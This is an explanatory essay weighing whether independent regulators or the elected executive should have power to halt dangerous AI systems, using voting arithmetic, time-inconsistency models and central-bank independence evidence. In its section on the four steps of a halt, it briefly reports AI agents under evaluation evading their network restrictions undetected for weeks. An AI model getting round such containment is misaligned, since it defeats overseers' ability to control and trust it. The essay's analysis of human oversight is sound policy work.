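# Who should be able to stop a dangerous AI system: independent regulators or the elected executive

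## What a power to halt consists of and what independence means

A halt is a government order that a company withhold, restrict, suspend or withdraw a dangerous product. Governments have long issued such orders for aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants. Congress has not decided who in the United States may halt an AI system. One candidate is the executive, which consists of the elected head of government, the ministers or secretaries, and the departments they direct. The other is an independent regulator, a public body whose heads the executive may not dismiss or instruct at will. The choice matters most when a halt is justified but unpopular, because an elected leader then has reasons to let the system run.

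The question became urgent in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut foreign nationals off from its two most capable models and the Supreme Court, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, let the president fire a trade commissioner over policy. Wilf-Townsend (2026) argues in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* that the dangers of political control had never been clearer, and that the Court had just taken away one of the usual remedies.

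### The four steps of a halt

Halting a dangerous AI system takes four steps, and the system keeps running if any of them fails. Someone must notice the danger, an official must find that it meets a legal test, someone must issue an order, and the order must survive the pressure and appeals that follow.

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, similarly define control over AI as a person's ability to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse it. They add that different parties hold these abilities today. Companies build the systems and make the decisions, while outside evaluators can examine the systems and give warnings but cannot stop anything. For example, Britain's AI Safety Institute, which tests frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), has no basis in legislation and no authority to act on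 what it finds, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026).

Independence helps more at some steps than at others. Noticing a danger depends mostly on access and skill. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating got around their network restrictions. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. Job security for a regulator would not have helped there. Independence starts to matter at the finding and the order, where an official may fear for their career. It matters again afterwards, when the executive or the legislature may reverse or pre-empt the regulator's decision.

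### Missed halts and wrongful halts

A missed halt is a failure to stop something that somebody should have stopped. A wrongful halt is an order to stop something that should have gone ahead, whether the official made a mistake or had an improper motive. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, finds both dangers in the red stop button beside an escalator. In February 2026 a man fell on an escalator at a station near Boston, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button. He later died. But anyone may also press the button for no reason, and a sudden stop can injure people.

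Economists have worked out the trade-off for committees. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, imagined a body of n members who each judge a proposal imperfectly, and which adopts the proposal when at least k of them approve. Let the proposal be a halt. If each member votes to halt a truly dangerous system with probability p, the body halts it with probability

P = Σ C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n.

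The same formula gives the chance of a wrongful halt if its input is the (lower) probability that a member votes to halt a safe system.

Suppose a commission has five members, each of whom correctly judges 80 per cent of dangerous systems and 80 per cent of safe ones. If a halt needs three votes, the commission fails to stop about 6 per cent of dangerous systems and halts about 6 per cent of safe ones. If a halt needs four votes, the commission halts less than 1 per cent of safe systems but fails to stop 26 per cent of dangerous ones. If a halt needs only two, it fails to stop less than 1 per cent of dangerous systems but halts 26 per cent of safe ones.

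The best rule depends on how rare dangerous systems are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If one system in a hundred is dangerous, Sah and Stiglitz's formula implies that these five commissioners should decide by majority when a missed halt does between 25 and 400 times as much harm as a wrongful one. Above 400 times, two votes should be enough, and above roughly 6,300, one vote should be. Much of the disagreement about how easy it should be to halt an AI system is about how much worse a missed halt is than a wrongful one.

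Adding reviewers can make a regulator less likely both to halt a safe system and to leave a dangerous one running. If each commissioner would make either error 20 per cent of the time, five voting by majority would make it about 6 per cent of the time. A larger panel takes more time and money, and the 6 per cent figure assumes that the members err independently. If all five rely on the developer's own test results, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and their error rate will be closer to that of a single commissioner.

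The same arithmetic applies to approvals in sequence. If an official, a minister and a judge must all agree before a halt takes effect, the arrangement works like a unanimity rule and prevents some justified halts. Protection from dismissal shelters an official who halts a system for a bad reason as well as one who has a good reason.

There is little evidence on whether regulators more often act needlessly or fail to act when they should. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation of environmental and health risks. Only four met their test for a false alarm, which requires that an authority acted and that later science showed, with high confidence, that the risk did not exist. The four were the American response to swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food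 irradiation and a corn blight. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and the science on another third remained unsettled. When the count first appeared, Cox (2007) objected in *Regulatory False Positives* that the criteria labelled many highly uncertain risks as real.

The objection has some force. The count excludes cases where the science is still in dispute, so four is better read as a minimum. The test also leaves out motive, and much of the worry about AI halts is about favouritism or spite. Perez's figures also suggest missed halts, since nobody stopped the system in roughly 80 per cent of 1,213 incidents of AI harm. But a list of harms is a poor source of evidence about wrongful halts.

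### Who could decide

The simplest choice is to give the power to a minister, who can act within hours and whom voters can hold responsible through the head of government. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would take this approach by creating a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

An agency inside a department has its own specialists but answers to that department's minister. The US government's AI testing centre is an example. Kornbluh (2026) notes in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* that the centre has changed its name twice but is still part of the Commerce Department.

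Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, prefers a commission of about five members with a chair, like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, because several members deliberate more and bring more perspectives than a single head. He would also like it to be independent, but doubts that the Supreme Court would now allow that. His fallback is a public promise by the president, which no court could enforce, to remove members only for stated reasons such as neglect or misconduct, a rule known as for-cause protection.

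The Court did leave an exception for the Federal Reserve, so an AI regulator modeled on a central bank is worth considering. Researchers who study central banks distinguish the freedom to choose goals from the freedom to use instruments to reach them, as Gilardi and Maggetti (2010) explain in *The independence of regulatory authorities*. An AI regulator could have only the second freedom. The legislature would define what is too dangerous, and the regulator would decide when a model meets that definition.

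Courts are better protected from politicians than any of these bodies, but judges wait for someone to bring a case, so they are more likely to review a halt than to start one.

The last candidate is a third-party verifier, a private body, often government-licensed, that tests AI models or audits their developers. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, favours independent standard-setting and auditing over a regulator under White House control. Wilf-Townsend would keep a federal agency behind the auditors for public accountability. A verifier can refuse to certify a model, but refusal halts the model only where the law requires certification before release.

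### How the law makes a body independent

Legislators determine a body's formal independence by deciding who appoints its head, how long the head's term lasts, who may remove the head and on what grounds, and where the budget comes from. Formal independence also depends on whether a minister may instruct the body in a particular case and whether the executive reviews its rules before they take effect.

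Gilardi (2002), in *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies*, turned most of them into a score. His index has 21 items, each running from 0 (least independent) to 1. A few of them show how it works:

| Rule | Scores 1 | In between | Scores 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term of the head | Over 8 years | 5 years: 0.6 | No fixed term |
| Who appoints the head | The agency's board | The legislature: 0.5 | One or two ministers |
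| Dismissal of the head | Impossible | Only for reasons unrelated to policy: 0.67 | At the appointer's discretion |
| Source of the budget | Outside the government | Mixed: 0.5 | The government |
| Who, apart from a court, may overturn decisions | Nobody | The government, with qualifications: 0.33 | The government, without conditions |

Gilardi sorts the items into five groups (the head, the board, relations with government and parliament, money and organisation, and regulatory powers), averages the items in each group, and then averages the five results. Among 33 regulators in seven West European countries, the scores ran from 0.00, where the government regulated directly, to 0.75 for the energy regulators of Italy and Belgium. Gilardi and Maggetti report that later work covering more countries found more formal independence among regulators of energy, telecoms and finance than among those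 responsible for food safety and the environment. An AI safety regulator would seem to belong with the second group, which European legislatures have protected less.

The equal weights produce some odd results. If a regulator's head and board are protected from dismissal over policy, letting a minister fire them at will lowers its score by less than 0.05. Gilardi concedes that any way of combining the items is arbitrary. Hanretty and Koop, in *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, tried to improve on this by treating independence as a hidden trait and estimating the weights from data on 175 agencies. But when they applied the method in *Shall the law set them free?* (2012), the rule on whether the head may hold other public offices carried more than twice the weight of the rule on dismissal. These weights measure how well a rule separates formally independent agencies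 from the rest, not how much it would protect an official during an unpopular halt.

Neither index has an item for ministerial instructions in a single case or for executive review of draft rules. The United States uses both. An executive order from President Trump directs the heads of independent agencies to align their priorities with the administration's and puts the agencies under White House cost-benefit review. AEI's *The sad myth of independent agencies* suggests this change may improve the agencies' economic analysis. AEI's *Responding to the erosion of independent regulation* is warier, arguing that closer review may make policy more consistent across government but also ties rules to shifting political priorities.

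### Independence on paper and in practice

Actual independence is how far a body makes decisions without political direction in practice, whatever its statute provides. Researchers disagree about how closely it matches the independence granted by law.

In *De facto independence after delegation*, Maggetti (2007) studied sixteen West European regulators. His measure of actual independence included how often people moved between politics and the agency, how often the two sides were in contact, how partisan the appointments were, and how much politicians influenced the agency's budget and decisions. He then used fuzzy-set analysis, which scores how fully each case meets a condition and looks for combinations of conditions that go with an outcome. He found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. Germany's financial regulator was more independent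 in practice than on paper, while Sweden's was less so. An agency's age mattered, as did the number of veto players, the parties or institutions whose consent is required to change policy.

Hanretty and Koop used a cruder measure on a broader sample. They collected the tenures of 321 chief executives at 87 agencies in 17 countries, then calculated how quickly the heads turned over and how often a new one arrived within six months of a change of government. Formal independence predicted actual independence, but the effect was modest. The rule of law had by far the largest effect. They estimated that the Greek financial regulator would need both Norway's respect for law and nearly the strongest statute in the sample to be as independent as its German counterpart.

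The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In Hanretty and Koop's data, too, the simple correlation between formal and actual independence is only 0.03. The link appears only after they control for the rule of law and veto players, which is hard to do in a study of sixteen cases. One possible explanation is that statutory protection helps, but countries with weaker legal traditions have tended to write more of it into law.

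Neither study observed a halt. Hanretty and Koop's measure has a weakness here, because an agency head who never displeases a minister may also stay in office for years. They checked the 26 heads who had served twelve years or more and found little sign of subservience. Still, long tenure shows that politicians left the head alone, which is weaker evidence of independence than an unpopular order that stood. Independence can also change after a legislature grants it. *National de-delegation in multi-level settings* (Rangoni and Thatcher, 2022) describes national politicians in Europe politicising regulators they had set up themselves.

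### Independence from industry

A regulator can be free of ministers and still defer to the companies it oversees. In the extreme case, known as capture, it serves the industry at the public's expense. Gilardi and Maggetti therefore score independence from politicians and independence from industry separately. Their assessment of independence from industry includes how often staff move between the agency and the companies, and whether the agency has enough money and a suitable organisation to do its work. In *Regulation after delegation*, Thatcher found that European regulators were well insulated from elected politicians, but the evidence on their relations with business was more mixed.

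Some design choices make a regulator more independent of the government but less independent of the industry. A regulator scores full marks for funding on Gilardi's index if its money comes from outside the government, which often means fees from the companies it regulates. That frees it from the finance ministry but may leave it dependent on the industry's goodwill, which is a concern in AI because a handful of companies would pay most of the fees.

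Britain's Financial Services Authority had more than 2,500 staff and, according to Gilardi and Maggetti, was independent of politicians on paper and in practice. But critics blamed its "light-touch" approach for failing to prevent the 2008 financial crisis, and the government decided to break it up.

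## Why elected leaders may delay a halt, and when they may rush one

The best-known argument for keeping politicians away from a decision comes from monetary economics. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) argued that even policymakers who share the public's goals and take the whole future into account can do worse by choosing the best action at each moment than by binding themselves in advance. This is because people act on what they expect the government to do later.

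Kydland and Prescott's simplest example is a flood plain. Society would be better off if nobody built houses there, but once the houses exist, it makes sense to protect them with dams and levees. If the government announces that it will never build any, nobody believes it, because everyone can see that it will want to once people have moved in. So people build the houses, and the Army Corps of Engineers then builds the dams. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The policy that was best to announce is no longer the most attractive when it is time to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott stress that the problem is "not due to myopia". Stokey (2003) notes in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the result was surprising because it holds even in a society of identical households.

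A government that has promised to halt dangerous AI systems may have good reason to break its promise once people depend on one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new system has an expected harm to society of 50 units, and that withholding it before release would do 20 units of harm. A year after release, hospitals and banks depend on it, and withdrawing it would do 60. The government then has good reason to leave the system in use, because withdrawing it would do more harm. The developer can predict this, so it does best to release early and sign up as many customers as it can. If it had believed the promise, it would have held the system back, and the harm to society would have been 20 units instead of 50.

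Robert Barro and David Gordon gave the inflation version its standard form in 1983. Let π be inflation and πᵉ the inflation that people expect. The government tries to minimise

(a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ),

where a measures how much it dislikes inflation and b how much it gains from surprising people, which briefly lowers unemployment. If the government takes expectations as fixed, it does best with inflation of b/a. But the public can do this sum too. People expect b/a, nobody is surprised, and the country gets the inflation without the jobs. Barro and Gordon also found that a government which faces the same choice over and over may hold back to protect its reputation. That is less help with AI, where halts may be too rare for a government to earn a reputation for carrying them out.

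Kenneth Rogoff's 1985 remedy was to appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does and whom politicians cannot overrule afterwards. The more weight the banker puts on inflation, the lower inflation will be. The AI equivalent is an official who is more averse to harm than the public is. If this official counts every unit of harm as one and a half, the harm of 50 becomes 75, which is more than the 60 lost by halting the system after release. The official would therefore halt it even then, and a developer who knows this has no reason to rush.

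The remedy can also lead an official to halt a system when halting does more harm than good. Suppose everyone thought a system was safe at release, but once it is widely used, its expected harm turns out to be 45. Nobody could have deterred the developer from releasing it, because nobody knew about the harm. Halting the system would cause a loss of 60. The same official counts the harm as 67.5 and so halts it, which leaves society 15 worse off because the halt prevents only 45 in expected harm.

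Time inconsistency also cannot by itself justify independence, because it is widespread. Alesina and Tabellini point out in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007) that it affects taxing and spending too, and societies seem reluctant to hand those decisions to independent officials.

### Harm that falls after the election

Leaders who face an election have a simpler reason to wait, and unlike the previous one, it is short-sighted. In another invented example, a system's expected harm is 50 and society would lose 20 by halting it, so halting is right. But only 15 per cent of the harm, or 7.5, would fall before the next election, and the leader waits because halting the system would lose them 10 in support.

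The leader would halt the system if more than 20 per cent of the harm fell before the election. So the same leader might stop the system early in a term but leave it running near the end of one. A commissioner with a long fixed term does not face an election and can compare 50 with 20. But the commissioner may not do so, because a secure job does not make someone care about the public.

Evidence on how voters treat prevention comes from natural disasters. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared county results in the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending on disaster relief and on preparedness, such as flood control. Raising relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points there, at a cost of roughly $27,000 per extra vote. Preparedness spending gained the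 party nothing measurable, although they estimate that each dollar of it prevented about $15 of future damage. Federal spending was in line with these incentives, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness between 1985 and 2004.

This seems to match the worked example, but some of their tests count against the explanation that voters notice only what happens just before an election. Relief in the final year had about the same effect as relief over three years. Preparedness projects that began and ended within a single presidential term still won no votes. Among relief programmes, direct payments to individuals helped the incumbent, but money for public purposes such as clearing debris did not.

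So voters may be less forgetful than the example assumes, but also less willing to reward prevention. If they don't reward benefits they cannot see, a leader may get no credit for preventing a disaster, even one that would have fallen entirely within the term. The example's figure of 7.5 would then be too high. Healy and Malhotra also found no clear electoral penalty for disaster damage itself, which further weakens a leader's reason to act early.

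Few people hear about a levee grant, but taking a popular AI model offline would be major news. Voters would notice the disruption, though they might never see the harm that the halt prevented.

### Whether halts are unpopular

Healy and Malhotra measured votes, which are an indirect guide to what people want. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short asked people directly, in two large national surveys, for *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024). A large majority of Americans supported more spending on prevention, even if it meant higher taxes or cuts elsewhere, and preferred it to spending on relief. Most kept this view after hearing arguments for relief. Ballot measures on disaster prevention also passed as often as other measures, which suggests that people meant what they said in the surveys.

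Both findings can be true if voters like prevention but rarely hear about it. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief. A leader who makes the same mistake may avoid a halt the public would have accepted. In that case, a published warning from a credible testing body might do as much good as an independent regulator, because the leader could cite it to justify a halt.

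McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, reported in September that US lawmakers were showing a broader willingness to regulate AI development. But people who favour regulation may still object to losing a model they use at work, so a leader could predict little about the reaction to a particular halt from support for halts in general.

The political reaction to a halt probably depends on who has something to lose. Withholding an unreleased model takes nothing away from the public, so the opposition would come mostly from the developer, its investors and the customers waiting for it. Withdrawing a widely used model hurts people who know what they have lost, and the people it protects don't know they would have been harmed. Even if a majority supported a halt, a leader could lose more votes and donations than they gained if the opponents cared more. The electoral argument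 for an independent regulator is therefore much stronger for withdrawing a popular model than for blocking a new one.

### When fear pushes leaders to act

In the reverse case, a public scare has frightened voters about a system whose expected harm is only 2. Society would still lose 20 from a halt, but the leader would now gain 10 in support. The leader halts the system, and society is 18 worse off.

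Gersen and Stephenson (2014) argue in *Over-Accountability* that even rational voters, when poorly informed, will sometimes reward a bad action over a good one. In those cases, accountability to voters makes officials' decisions worse. This can lead elected leaders to miss a halt that is needed or to order one that isn't.

Healy and Malhotra suggest that airline security after the September 11 attacks may be a case of overreaction. Their other examples are more mixed. Experts had called the flood danger in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina hit New Orleans that August. In 2006, 64 per cent of Californians voted for a $4.1 billion flood-control bond. The scare led voters to fund work that experts already wanted. Some halts after an AI disaster would likewise be overdue, but it would be hard to tell these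 from overreactions, as it is with the shutdowns of nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011.

Public concern also fades quickly. In late 2006, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. The questions were not identical, but the drop is too large for that difference to explain much of it. A halt that depends on public alarm may therefore end while the AI system is still dangerous.

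Critics have complained that the US government acted too hastily when it restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. In a commentary, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the government relied on verbal evidence, that nobody reported an expert-led evaluation, and that Anthropic had to negotiate privately to get the restrictions lifted. Cato also warns that a White House with such loose powers could use them to punish companies it dislikes.

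These criticisms are about procedure, and they could all be correct even if the models were dangerous. They also don't by themselves justify an independent regulator. Cato expects a new agency with the power to approve models to suffer from capture and politicisation as well, and it wants Congress to write clear standards, with published reasons and a right of appeal. A minister could work under those rules too. Better procedure may therefore provide much of the protection against rushed halts that people hope to get from independence. It helps much less with delay, because a leader who does nothing usually has no decision to publish and no order for a court to review.

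### Which decisions suit unelected officials

Economists have tried to work out when voters are better served by officials they cannot remove. In *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), Maskin and Tirole model two periods, with an official choosing between two options in each. The popular option is right with probability p, which is above one half. The official knows which option is right and, with probability c, wants what voters would want if they knew the facts. An elected official must stand for re-election between the periods, while a "judge" stays on regardless. Maskin and Tirole say that most of their conclusions about judges also apply to appointed regulators.

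The table gives their formulas for the expected number of right decisions out of two, with an example where p is 0.6 and c is 0.8.

| Who decides | Right decisions out of two | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| The public, by referendum | 2p | 1.20 |
| An official whom voters cannot remove | 2c | 1.60 |
| An elected official who cares most about staying in office | p + c | 1.40 |
| An elected official who cares most about the decision | c[1 + c + 2p(1 − c)] | 1.63 |

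An elected official who cares most about staying in office panders by picking the popular option in the first period, whatever she knows. Voters learn nothing about her from this, because any official in her position would do the same. An elected official who cares most about the decision does slightly better than the judge. She acts as the judge would at first, but voters can replace her if her choice suggests she does not share their interests.

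Maskin and Tirole conclude that unelected officials are most useful when the public knows little about the right answer, when finding it is hard, and when results take a long time to show. The second condition matters because a politician who intends to follow public opinion has no reason to do the work of finding the answer. All three conditions seem to fit AI halts. Few voters can judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon, and testing for this takes skills that few people have.

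The results of a halt are also slow to appear. A failure to halt may become obvious within days, but a justified halt prevents the event that would have proved it right. This matters in the model because even an official who is desperate to stay in office will choose correctly in the first period if voters are likely enough to learn before the election whether the choice was right. The score in the illustration then rises to 1.80, better than the judge's.

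Maskin and Tirole see a use for independent evaluators who advise or monitor elected officials without sharing their power. They suggest that these monitors should not be elected, since an elected monitor might also pander to voters. For AI, this would mean an independent institute that tests systems and publishes its findings, while a minister decides whether to halt them. The institute would need to explain what harm a halted system could have done, so that voters could credit the minister for preventing it.

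The model also contains an argument against independence. The more important a decision is, the more an official cares about getting it right compared with staying in office, and so the less she panders. Maskin and Tirole conclude that elected officials should take the most important decisions, such as going to war. Halting a system that might kill millions would surely be one of these, while suspending a system that makes fraud somewhat easier would not. On this view, an independent regulator should handle the routine cases and the president the gravest.

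That conclusion is weaker for AI than for war. The model assumes that officials care about important decisions because they want to be remembered for great things. But a president who prevents a catastrophe by halting an AI system may be remembered for wrecking an industry over nothing. The model also assumes that elected and unelected officials are equally likely to share the public's interests. Maskin and Tirole leave out how judges and commissioners get their jobs. If the president appoints them, the gap between elected and unelected officials may be smaller than it appears in the table.

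In Alesina and Tabellini's model, a politician wants to do just well enough to win re-election, while a bureaucrat wants to look as talented as possible to professional peers and future employers. Results depend on ability and effort. When a task is hard and ability varies widely, extra effort does little to change the politician's chance of re-election, so the politician makes less effort. The bureaucrat makes more, because good results on such a task reveal more about talent. Alesina and Tabellini conclude that technical tasks suit bureaucrats.

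This supports the case for a specialist AI regulator, but many of the people who might later hire a regulator work at the companies being regulated. They may admire someone who understands their models but still not want to hire someone who shut one down. Central bankers don't have quite the same problem, because few of their potential employers would gain much from high inflation.

The second part of *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini 2008) extends the analysis to officials with several tasks. Bureaucrats do better where time inconsistency or short-termism is a problem, or where vested interests have large stakes. Politicians do better where it is unclear what society wants and flexibility is valuable, or where the losers from a policy need compensation. AI halts meet some of the conditions in each group.

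### Tucker's tests

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, is more skeptical than the economists about giving technical work to independent officials. In *Unelected Power*, Tucker (2018) argues that expertise alone cannot justify independence, because experts can publicly advise a politician who then decides. He would make an agency independent only after wide public debate, and only if it met seven conditions, which the economics blog Money and Banking reprints in *Making Unelected Power Legitimate*.

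The case for letting an independent regulator halt AI systems requires that governments cannot credibly commit to doing so themselves, which is true if developers expect them to back down. It also requires that society's preferences be reasonably stable and concern a major social cost. The cost could be major, but people have not had long to decide how much AI risk to accept, so their preferences may not be stable.

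The legislature must be able to specify the goal. "Make AI safe and beneficial" would not be specific enough. In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, Tucker criticises the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau because its statutory objectives are "too vague and cross-cutting". A law that told a regulator to stop any model that gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon would be much closer to what he wants, though the regulator would still have to decide what counts as substantial.

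Tucker also requires confidence that the agency's tools will work, and a community of outside experts who can judge the agency. A halt should work on a model that runs only on its developer's computers, but it works badly if the model's files have been available for anyone to download, since no regulator can recall the copies. Outside experts on AI exist, but many have ties to the developers.

The hardest condition to meet is that the agency should not make big choices about who gains and who loses, society's values, or the distribution of political power. Halting one company's best model sends customers to its rivals, possibly in another country. It may also mean weighing a small chance of mass death against medical research that the model would have sped up. A general power to halt AI for the public good would badly fail this condition, but a legislature could settle some of these choices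 in advance by limiting the agency to a short list of catastrophic dangers.

Legislators must also be able to oversee the agency, which is difficult when much of the evidence is secret. Tucker calls bank supervision a "trust us" regime, because supervisors say they cannot publish the state of a bank, and legislators cannot hold them to account until something has failed. An AI regulator would also have to protect trade secrets, and it could not safely publish instructions for getting a model to design a pathogen. Tucker's last condition is that society must be able to give officials enough prestige to keep them loyal to the agency's goal. Central bankers have that prestige, but a new AI commission would have to earn it, perhaps by making unpopular decisions that turn out well.

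Under these tests, a narrow power over a few well-defined dangers might qualify for independence, but a broad one would not. Tucker thinks a function that cannot pass the tests should stay under political control.

Some of Tucker's advice on designing independent agencies is also relevant to halting AI systems. He wants a committee whose members have equal votes and long, staggered terms, and an appointment process that stops any one politician from filling it with allies. He would not let an independent agency impose ruinous fines. Halting a company's main product could be just as ruinous, which is a reason to prefer short suspensions with a review at the end. He would also have an agency consult elected representatives before using its powers in a way that legislators never contemplated, which could happen often with AI.

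### The case for the executive

Democratic consent is the most basic argument for leaving halts to the executive. A halt can destroy jobs and take away tools that millions of people use. Voters can remove a president who halts a popular model by mistake, but not an independent regulator who does so. Even Tucker, who defends independent central banks, argues that elections let people despise the government of the day without turning against the system of government, and that decisions by officials whom nobody can remove may slowly erode trust in that system.

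The executive may also have evidence that a regulator lacks, because intelligence agencies report to it. Evidence that a foreign government has stolen a model, or that a terrorist group is using one, would normally reach the president first. Congress could give commissioners security clearances and a right to see the evidence, but the executive would still have to hand it over, and could delay if it wanted the model to keep running.

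Coordination may be the executive's greatest advantage. Halting a leading model could affect the armed forces, exports and allied governments that use it. It might also be pointless unless other countries halted similar models. A president can negotiate with those countries, direct the departments involved and ask Congress for money to compensate the losers. A commission can do little of this. Alesina and Tabellini conclude that politicians are preferable in such circumstances, where policies work better in combination and losers need compensation.

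A minister can also act faster than a committee that has to assemble, hear evidence and vote. Days could matter if a model were helping with an attack already under way. But this speed is also the haste that Cato complains of, and a legislature could get some of it from a commission by letting the chair order a brief emergency suspension.

A president who has won an election on a promise to control AI has a mandate to resist the industry. A president can also answer a lobbying campaign on national television, while most voters could not name a single commissioner. This argument conflicts with Alesina and Tabellini's conclusion that bureaucrats are preferable where vested interests have large stakes. Which view is right depends on whether companies exert influence mainly through donations and warnings about economic growth, which work better on politicians, or through job offers and control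 of technical information, which work better on regulators.

Most of these advantages support letting the executive order a halt much more strongly than they support letting it prevent one. A president with secret evidence of danger needs the power to act on it, but not the power to stop a commission from acting on its own evidence. The law could let either of them order a halt, so that a leader who wanted to wait until after the election could not delay one alone.

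Letting either the president or the commission order a halt would produce more wrongful halts than giving the power to one of them. If each misjudged one system in five, independently of the other, Sah and Stiglitz's formula implies that they would miss 4 per cent of dangerous systems but halt 36 per cent of safe ones. Making the president's orders expire unless the commission confirmed them would reduce wrongful halts, but the commission alone would then decide which halts lasted.

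## Central bank independence and inflation

Economists have tested the case for independent officials more thoroughly in central banking than anywhere else, and raising interest rates resembles halting an AI system in some ways. When a central bank raises rates, borrowers soon pay more, firms invest less and some people lose their jobs. Inflation usually falls a year or more later, which benefits everyone a little, but nobody can point to the price rises that didn't happen. The drawbacks of a halt are also immediate, and few people notice its benefits.

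Governments facing an election also have a reason to delay raising interest rates, because the brief gain in jobs that Barro and Gordon described may come before the vote and the inflation after it.

Economists began comparing central banks after the 1970s, when the same oil shocks affected countries very differently. Prices rose by an average of 12.6 per cent a year in Britain but only 4.9 per cent in West Germany, whose central bank, the Bundesbank, was among the most independent in the world.

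### How economists score central banks

In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) read the central bank laws of 72 countries, 21 of them rich, for the years 1950 to 1989. They scored each law on 16 items, from 0 (least independent) to 1 (most independent), and combined the scores using weights they thought plausible.

| Group of rules | Weight | Example of a rule that scores 1 | Example of a rule that scores 0 |
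|---|---|---|---|
| The governor's appointment, term, dismissal and other offices | 0.20 | The law has no provision for dismissal | The executive may dismiss the governor unconditionally |
| Who makes monetary policy | 0.15 | The bank has the final word on its legal objectives | The executive always has priority |
| The bank's objectives | 0.15 | Stable prices come first, and the bank has the final word | The objectives leave out stable prices |
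| Limits on lending to the government | 0.50 | The bank may not make advances to the government | The law sets no limit |

Dismissal is one of four items in the first group, so it carries only a twentieth of the total weight. If a country that allowed dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy began letting the executive fire the governor at will, its score would fall by about 0.04. Gilardi's index of regulators has the same weakness.

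The index also gives a bank a higher independence score if the law tells it to put stable prices first, although such an instruction leaves it less free. Two other economists, Debelle and Fischer, objected to this and scored the bank's goal separately, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* (2007).

Among the rich countries, inflation was lower where the legal score was higher. The seven countries with the highest scores in the 1980s had average inflation of about 5 per cent, compared with about 8 per cent for the seven with the lowest. In the full statistical analysis, a score of 0.7 rather than 0.2, roughly the difference between West Germany and Norway, was associated with inflation about three percentage points lower.

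However, the limits on lending accounted for this result. When Cukierman and colleagues tested the other groups of rules, including those on the governor's appointment and dismissal, they found that none contributed significantly. The Congressional Research Service notes that researchers in this field tend to neglect this finding. It is a problem for anyone who cites central banks as a reason to protect the head of an AI regulator from dismissal.

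A limit on lending directly stops ministers from paying their bills with newly created money. The closest equivalent for AI might be a law that stops ministers from waiving safety rules for models their departments want to use. Still, the result doesn't prove that rules on dismissal are useless. No rich country in the sample replaced its governor more than once every five years on average, whatever its law allowed, so stricter rules had little to prevent.

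In *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, Alesina and Summers (1993) made the best-known comparison, covering sixteen members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They found that countries with politically controlled central banks tended to have higher and more variable inflation. Their chart of average inflation from 1955 to 1988 became a textbook illustration, as in Macmillan's *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence*. They also found little sign that political control affected growth, unemployment or real interest rates, so independence seemed to lower inflation with no economic drawback.

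Central bank independence may not reduce the unemployment needed to bring inflation down. In theory it should, because workers and firms should moderate their demands if independence makes a promise of low inflation believable. But Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, cites several studies in which lowering inflation took no less unemployment under independent central banks, and apparently more. These findings weaken the hope that developers would believe an independent AI regulator's threats before they had seen it halt a system.

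### Why the turnover of governors mattered

In the 51 developing countries, the legal score did not predict inflation. The median score was about a third in both groups, so the developing countries' laws looked no weaker. Cukierman and colleagues therefore also counted how often each country changed its central bank governor. The table compares a few countries in the 1980s, with inflation converted from logarithmic figures to ordinary percentages.

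| Country | Legal score | Changes of governor per year | Average inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 0.69 | 0.1 | 3% |
| United States | 0.48 | 0.1 | 5% |
| Turkey | 0.46 | 0.4 | 51% |
| Argentina | 0.40 | 1.0 | 318% |
| Japan | 0.18 | 0.3 | 3% |

By law, Turkey's central bank was nearly as independent as the Federal Reserve, but Turkey replaced its governor four times as often. Argentina's law set a four-year term, but by tradition the governor offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed. Between 1950 and 1989, the average governor lasted about 13 months.

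Turnover of central bank governors was a strong predictor of inflation in developing countries. Cukierman and colleagues estimated that if a country with 11 per cent inflation went from changing governors every five years to every two, its inflation would rise to about 23 per cent. One explanation is that frequent turnover gives a government more chances to pick an obedient governor. Another is that governors who expect to leave before the next election have little reason to start policies whose results will come after they leave. The link was clearest where governors lasted less than four years, about the length of an electoral term.

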